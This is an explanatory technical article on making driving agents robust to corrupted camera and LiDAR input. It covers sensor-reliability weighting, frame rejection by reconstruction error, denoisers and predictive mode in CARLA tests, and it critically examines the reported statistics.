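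A second weight sets how much the system relies on each sensor relative to the other. It depends on the lower quartile of each sensor's variances, so mud on a third of the lens barely changes it. The system keeps each sensor's share between 0.15 and 0.85, so this weight alone cannot exclude either sensor completely. The system then multiplies each cell's features by both weights.

Tao and colleagues tested the system on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km in length. The faults lasted the whole route. The table shows the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. TransFuser is an established system that combines the two sensors without estimating their reliability. Each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations of about 5 to 7 points.

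| Corrupted sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The lead is largest when both sensors are corrupted, a condition that WISER's multi-sensor tests exclude. These scores can't be compared with WISER's because the tasks, sensors and scoring differ. The table also lacks results with clean sensors, so it doesn't show how much performance each system lost.

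It also does not compare weighting with switching. That comparison would require a system that drives on the clean LiDAR alone when the camera fails. Tao and colleagues tested a LiDAR-only system but report its score only with a corrupted LiDAR (16.8). They note that it often ran red lights because a LiDAR cannot detect their colour, which supports their argument for keeping whatever remains of the camera image.

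In another test, they removed the weights from the trained system and destroyed about half of both inputs. The predicted path was off by about 1.3 m without any weights, 0.4 m with only the weight for trust between sensors, and 0.3 m with both weights. These figures may exaggerate the benefit of the weights, since the later layers had trained with them in place.

The weights also respond much less to camera faults than to LiDAR faults. When 90% of the LiDAR data was corrupted, the LiDAR's average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01. The same level of corruption in the camera data lowered the camera's weight only from 0.50 to 0.38. The clean LiDAR's weight rose to 0.34, so the damaged camera was still weighted slightly more than the working LiDAR.

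VG-SAF largely avoids the problem with real events because it judges whether an image looks damaged, rather than comparing it with a prediction. A cyclist who appears suddenly in a clear image should not reduce the camera's weight much. But VG-SAF has to learn what damage looks like, and Tao and colleagues trained and tested it on the same families of faults, although the tests used new routes, new random seeds and some new severities. An additional test used generic masks that matched none of the training faults exactly.

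Those faults don't include late and frozen frames, which would be hard to add because a single old frame looks normal. Surprise could reveal such a frame if the model's prediction is still correct. An agent could therefore use both signals, switching off a sensor only when its image looks damaged or conflicts with both the prediction and the other sensors. For a complete loss of signal, Tao and colleagues recommend a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy, because their weights can no longer identify any reliable part of the image.

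## Rejecting bad frames when there is only one camera

When an agent has a single camera and the image turns white, its only other source of information is its world model's prediction of the present moment. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* includes a second WISER method for this case, which decides at every frame whether the agent should use the camera or the prediction.

### Scoring a frame without the memory

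The method needs a number that is low for ordinary frames and high for corrupted ones. Despite the study's title, the main version uses reconstruction error for this, not surprise. The encoder turns the frame into a code, the decoder redraws the frame from the code, and the score is the average difference over all $N$ pixel values:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i - \hat{x}_i|$$

A model trained on clean driving can reconstruct an ordinary street fairly well. Its reconstruction error should be larger for a street covered in coloured fringes, because its training data included no such images.

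Zollicoffer and colleagues set the threshold five standard deviations above the average error on clean driving. With invented figures, an average of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.004 give a threshold of 0.040. If the errors on clean frames were normally distributed, only about one clean frame in 3.5 million would exceed it, or about one every four days at ten frames per second. But the error depends on what is in the street, so unusually high values may be much more common. Without assuming a particular distribution, we can guarantee only that at most one clean frame in 26 exceeds the threshold.

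The model normally uses its memory $h_t$ when it encodes and redraws a frame. For the score, the method replaces this with the initial memory $h_0$, which contains nothing about the drive so far, so the score doesn't depend on how far the model's predictions have drifted. Suppose the camera turns white for 1.5 seconds just as the car ahead starts braking at 5 m/s². The model keeps predicting an unchanged gap, so its prediction ends up 5.6 m too large. In the one-number filter from earlier, the first clean frame would then cause a surprise of about 13.6 nats, more than the 10.9 from the faulty reading. An agent that rejected frames by surprise might reject this clean frame too, continue on its predictions, and find the next clean frame even more surprising.

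The score cannot detect a frozen camera because the old frames look normal, and the single-input CARLA tests did not include latency.

### What happens to each frame

Each frame goes through up to three steps:

1. Score the frame. If the score is below the threshold, accept the frame as clean.
2. Otherwise, denoise the frame and score the result. If that score is below the threshold, accept the denoised frame.
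3. Otherwise, reject the frame as too corrupted to use.

In the main version, the world model is also the denoiser: it reconstructs the frame from the code and the real memory $h_t$. Because the decoder was trained on clean images, its reconstruction should leave out much of the noise.

While the method accepts frames, the agent drives as usual, in what Zollicoffer and colleagues call ground-truth mode. When the method rejects a frame, the agent switches to predictive mode, where the code comes from the prior, as in the imagined futures used for training. The table shows six frames with invented scores and the threshold of 0.040.

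| Frame | Camera image | Score | Score after denoising | Agent uses | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0.021 | not needed | Frame | Carries on |
| 2 | Slightly grainy | 0.055 | 0.030 | Denoised frame | Carries on |
| 3 | White | 0.310 | 0.090 | Prediction | Carries on |
| 4 | White | 0.310 | 0.095 | Prediction | Carries on |
| 5 | Clean | 0.022 | not needed | Frame | Reset |
| 6 | Clean | 0.020 | not needed | Frame | Carries on |

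The white image at frame 3 never reaches the memory, so at frame 4 the memory would still contain the stationary car from the earlier example.

An experiment with another CARLA driver suggests that this protection is worth having. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022) presents MILE, which has a recurrent world model similar to an RSSM. MILE learned by imitating an expert, not by reinforcement learning. Adding Gaussian noise to its past latent state lowered its driving score from 62.1 to 48.8 and roughly halved its reward, even though the camera images were clean.

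At frame 5, the agent performs a context reset, which realigns its latent state with the accepted frame in case the predictions have drifted. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not explain exactly how the reset is calculated. If it returned the memory to $h_0$, it would remove the drift but also everything the agent remembered correctly, such as the pedestrian behind the parked van.

MILE's results give some idea of how much such a reset would hurt performance. When MILE rebuilt its state from zero at every step, using the last 12 frames, it scored 61.1, about the same as with a continuous memory. A version that used only a single frame scored 59.6 and earned 13% less reward. So a reset does little harm if the agent has a series of clean frames to rebuild its state from, but after a long whiteout it has only one at first. Resets could also be frequent. If noise hits 75% of frames at random and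 the method rejects every noisy frame, three out of four clean frames follow a rejected one and trigger a reset.

The second check has a possible weakness too. The decoder can produce only the kinds of image it has learned, so it should be able to reconstruct its own output easily. Even a white frame might therefore pass once the model has replaced it with an imagined street, which the agent would then treat as an observation. The study does not report how many frames the method accepted, denoised and rejected, which would show whether this happens.

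### The comparison in CARLA

In the 192 single-input settings on the Four Lane task, Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the method with the unprotected DreamerV3 agent, a median filter, and HRSSM, the world model that learns from partly masked video.

Frame rejection scored highest under every noise type. As the noise increased, the other three methods' scores fell further below zero, but frame rejection's did not. The researchers report a similar pattern on the Stop Sign and Right Turn tasks. These results, like most of the study's driving results, appear only as plots, so it is hard to say how large the lead is.

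The median filter was a weak baseline for most of these faults. It replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. If one pixel in a patch of road has a brightness of 0.9 and its neighbours have about 0.3, the filter changes it to about 0.3. This suits Gaussian noise, but the filter, like averaging, does not help when glare or jitter brightens all the neighbouring pixels.

HRSSM's low scores are more informative because its designers built it to handle disturbed images. But it has no way to reject a white frame, and its designers' tests usually left the relevant object visible, a criticism that Zollicoffer and colleagues make of such methods in general.

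A harder test would have compared the agent with one that uses a simpler rejection method, such as reusing the last good frame whenever a new frame's average brightness is abnormal. That comparison would have shown how much of the gain comes from the world model and how much from discarding obviously bad images.

Frame rejection also raised the average output quality of Cosmos Predict 2.5 from 0.755 to 0.810 in the robot-pouring test described earlier. No agent acted on the model's predictions in that test, so the result is only weak evidence about driving.

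### Three ways to detect a bad frame

The printed CARLA scores come from tests that replaced one part of the method. In one set, the agent rejected frames based on either surprise or the ResNet-18 classifier from the previous section. The table shows the average score and spread on the Four Lane task.

| Noise | Classifier, 75% of frames | Surprise, 75% of frames | Classifier, 87.5% of frames | Surprise, 87.5% of frames |
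|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 571.9 ± 223.6 | 241.7 ± 287.7 | 391.2 ± 191.4 | 164.1 ± 259.1 |
| Chromatic aberration | −188.4 ± 359.9 | 105.5 ± 191.3 | −439.1 ± 421.7 | −18.1 ± 250.1 |
| Jitter | −466.1 ± 474.7 | 71.7 ± 194.9 | −1,237.0 ± 638.3 | 39.2 ± 104.4 |
| Glare | −578.1 ± 633.9 | 100.4 ± 130.7 | −717.2 ± 622.4 | 55.1 ± 96.9 |
| Occlusion | 483.5 ± 285.9 | 275.6 ± 332.8 | 228.6 ± 199.5 | 257.5 ± 281.4 |

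The classifier beat surprise on Gaussian noise, and at 75% also under occlusion, but its training did not transfer to the other three types. Surprise never did very well, but its average never fell below −18. Averaged over the five types at 75%, surprise scored 159 and the classifier −35. Surprise is therefore the safer choice unless the designer knows which fault to expect, in which case the classifier is better.

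Surprise may have scored only 242 under Gaussian noise because drifting predictions made clean frames look suspicious, the problem described above, but Zollicoffer and colleagues do not test this. Results for the main detector, reconstruction error without memory, appear only in the plots, so the table does not show how much better it is than surprise.

### Two other denoisers

In the other set of tests, the researchers kept the main detector and varied the denoiser. Prior interpolation blends the camera frame with the world model's predicted image. If the model predicts a brightness of 0.3 for a pixel, glare raises the camera's value to 1, and the two are weighted equally, the result is 0.65. Restormer is a general image-restoration network that the researchers used off the shelf. For these tests, the columns vary the intensity of the noise instead of the proportion.

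| Noise | Interpolation, intensity 0.625 | Restormer, intensity 0.625 | Interpolation, intensity 0.75 | Restormer, intensity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 316.7 ± 256.1 | 262.7 ± 221.1 | 258.3 ± 288.6 | 237.0 ± 299.1 |
| Chromatic aberration | 228.2 ± 194.6 | 180.1 ± 177.3 | 205.6 ± 273.4 | 144.7 ± 218.4 |
| Jitter | 265.3 ± 295.0 | 196.1 ± 170.1 | 183.8 ± 401.4 | 186.9 ± 193.3 |
| Glare | 466.4 ± 242.9 | 308.8 ± 211.7 | 448.2 ± 274.3 | 256.6 ± 217.4 |
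| Occlusion | 334.8 ± 163.0 | 305.7 ± 185.4 | 255.9 ± 189.9 | 215.4 ± 185.4 |

Interpolation had the higher average in nine of the ten comparisons, and its lead was largest under glare. That makes sense because a restoration network works only from the damaged frame, and a nearly white frame contains little to restore. The predicted image can supply what is missing. But blending also weakens real changes, so a cyclist who appears in the frame but not in the prediction would look half transparent.

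### Reading the spreads

Ranking the denoisers is risky because nearly all the spreads in the second table overlap. For example, under Gaussian noise at an intensity of 0.75, interpolation leads by 21 points, but the spreads are close to 300.

Overlap alone doesn't prove that two methods are equal, since an average over many episodes can be precise even if single episodes vary widely. The number of episodes decides this, and Zollicoffer and colleagues do not state it for these tables, or say what the ± figures measure. If they are standard deviations between episodes, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

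$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes per method. Interpolation's lead of 192 points under the stronger glare is 1.2 standard errors with 5 episodes, which could easily be chance, but 3.9 with 50, which could not. The lead of 21 points under Gaussian noise would need about 1,500 episodes to reach two standard errors. By contrast, the gap of 679 points between surprise and the classifier under glare exceeds two standard errors even with 5 episodes.

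An agent that averages 242 with a standard deviation of 288 probably has many episodes near or below zero, and for a car those episodes may matter more than the average.

### How long predictions can replace the camera

In predictive mode, each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. In the braking example, the agent overestimates the gap by 0.6 m after half a second, 2.5 m after one second and 10 m after two. If the car ahead was 20 m away at the start, the agent hits it after about 2.8 seconds, while its latent state still represents a safe distance.

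A better world model would reduce some of this drift, but it could not predict events that its memory contains no sign of. If a child runs into the road after the camera fails, the model may have learned that children sometimes do this, but it cannot detect this child. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 m for every second the camera is out.

*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* measures most directly how long a driver can rely on predictions. Its model, MILE, drove part of each two-second window on imagined states and actions and the rest on camera images. Its driving score in CARLA did not fall significantly until the imagined part exceeded 30% of the window. At 60%, the score was lower but still well above that of a driver that used single frames and had no memory.

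Each gap lasted only 0.6 seconds (30% of two seconds) and was followed by 1.4 seconds of clean images. MILE also switched modes on a fixed schedule, so it did not have to detect bad images. The result shows that predictions can bridge short gaps in camera images while driving in town traffic, but under easier conditions than a WISER agent has.

Even with noise in 75% of frames, the gaps between clean frames may be just as short. If the noise hits frames at random, a run of bad frames lasts 4 frames on average, and fewer than 2% of runs last 15 frames or longer. At 87.5%, the average run is 8 frames, and about 15% of runs last 15 frames or longer. Mud on a lens could spoil hundreds of frames in a row. WISER's actor trained in imagined futures of 15 steps, so during longer runs it acts on longer chains of predictions than it did in training.

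One remedy is to limit how long the agent relies on its predictions. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms in simulated kitchens. Its method, MINT, replaces a lost camera's view with predicted images. It stops using them for the rest of the task as soon as one of several checks fails, one of which limits the length of the prediction. The robot then continues without that view, as it has been trained to do. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe no comparable limit for predictive mode.

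MINT's most useful check compares a predicted view from the robot's wrist camera with the real one, which requires a second working camera. When every camera failed, Jiang and colleagues used only a short extrapolation of the last images, which added almost nothing to the benefit of training with missing views. When all cameras were lost 30% of the way through a task, one robot policy with MINT completed 5% of the pick-and-place scenes it could solve with working cameras, and none without MINT. A driving agent that loses its only camera is probably worse off, because traffic moves while kitchen objects mostly stay where they are.

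### Real scenes that look like faults

Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image is to the model, and a working camera can also deliver unfamiliar images. Suppose an overturned lorry covers 10% of the frame and the model misdraws it by 0.5 per pixel value. With the invented figures from before, the score rises from 0.020 to 0.068, above the threshold of 0.040. A pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume who covers 1% of the frame would raise it only to about 0.025. The method is therefore most likely to reject a frame when the unfamiliar object in it is large, which often means that the object is close.

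The denoising step could make this worse. If the model redraws the scene without the lorry, the new image may pass the second check, and the agent would drive on as though the road were clear.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) develops ways to use world models to detect when an environment's appearance or rules suddenly change. A high score can therefore mean a broken camera or a changed world, and the agent cannot tell which from the score alone.

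The fixed threshold also causes a slower version of this problem. If an agent trained by day keeps driving after dark, every frame may exceed the threshold, and the agent could stay in predictive mode even though its camera works. Recalculating the threshold for each kind of weather and light would help, but only in conditions the designers have foreseen.

### Pulling over on predictions

The WISER researchers' answer to these limits is that the agent doesn't have to understand an unfamiliar scene. It only needs a latent state stable enough to carry out a cautious response, such as pulling over. Their evidence is the accident or blocked-road test mentioned earlier:

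| Agent | Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No special response | 72.2 ± 46.3 | 100% |
| Cautious manoeuvre | 266.1 ± 270.9 | 63.29% |
| Cautious manoeuvre with frame rejection | 390.2 ± 134.4 | 7.69% |

The last two agents had the same instruction, so the difference between them should come from frame rejection.

Zollicoffer and colleagues do not state how many attempts each agent made. If the failure rates are shares of attempts, the smallest counts that match them are 1 failure in 13 with rejection and 50 in 79 without. One failure in 13 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 36%, still well below 63%. So the improvement is probably real, but the true failure rate with rejection could be several times the reported one.

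It is also unclear what counted as a failure, which could mean hitting the wreck or stopping safely in the lane without reaching the roadside. The researchers do not say when the manoeuvre began, how long it took, or whether other traffic was moving nearby. These details matter because an agent that rejects images of the accident pulls over using a predicted road that may not include the accident. If the wreck or another car were where the agent planned to stop, a stable latent state could guide it smoothly into a collision.

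The test also lacks a comparison with a fallback that doesn't use the latent state, such as braking gently while holding the wheel at its last angle. On a straight road, that might work as well as using predictions to pull over.
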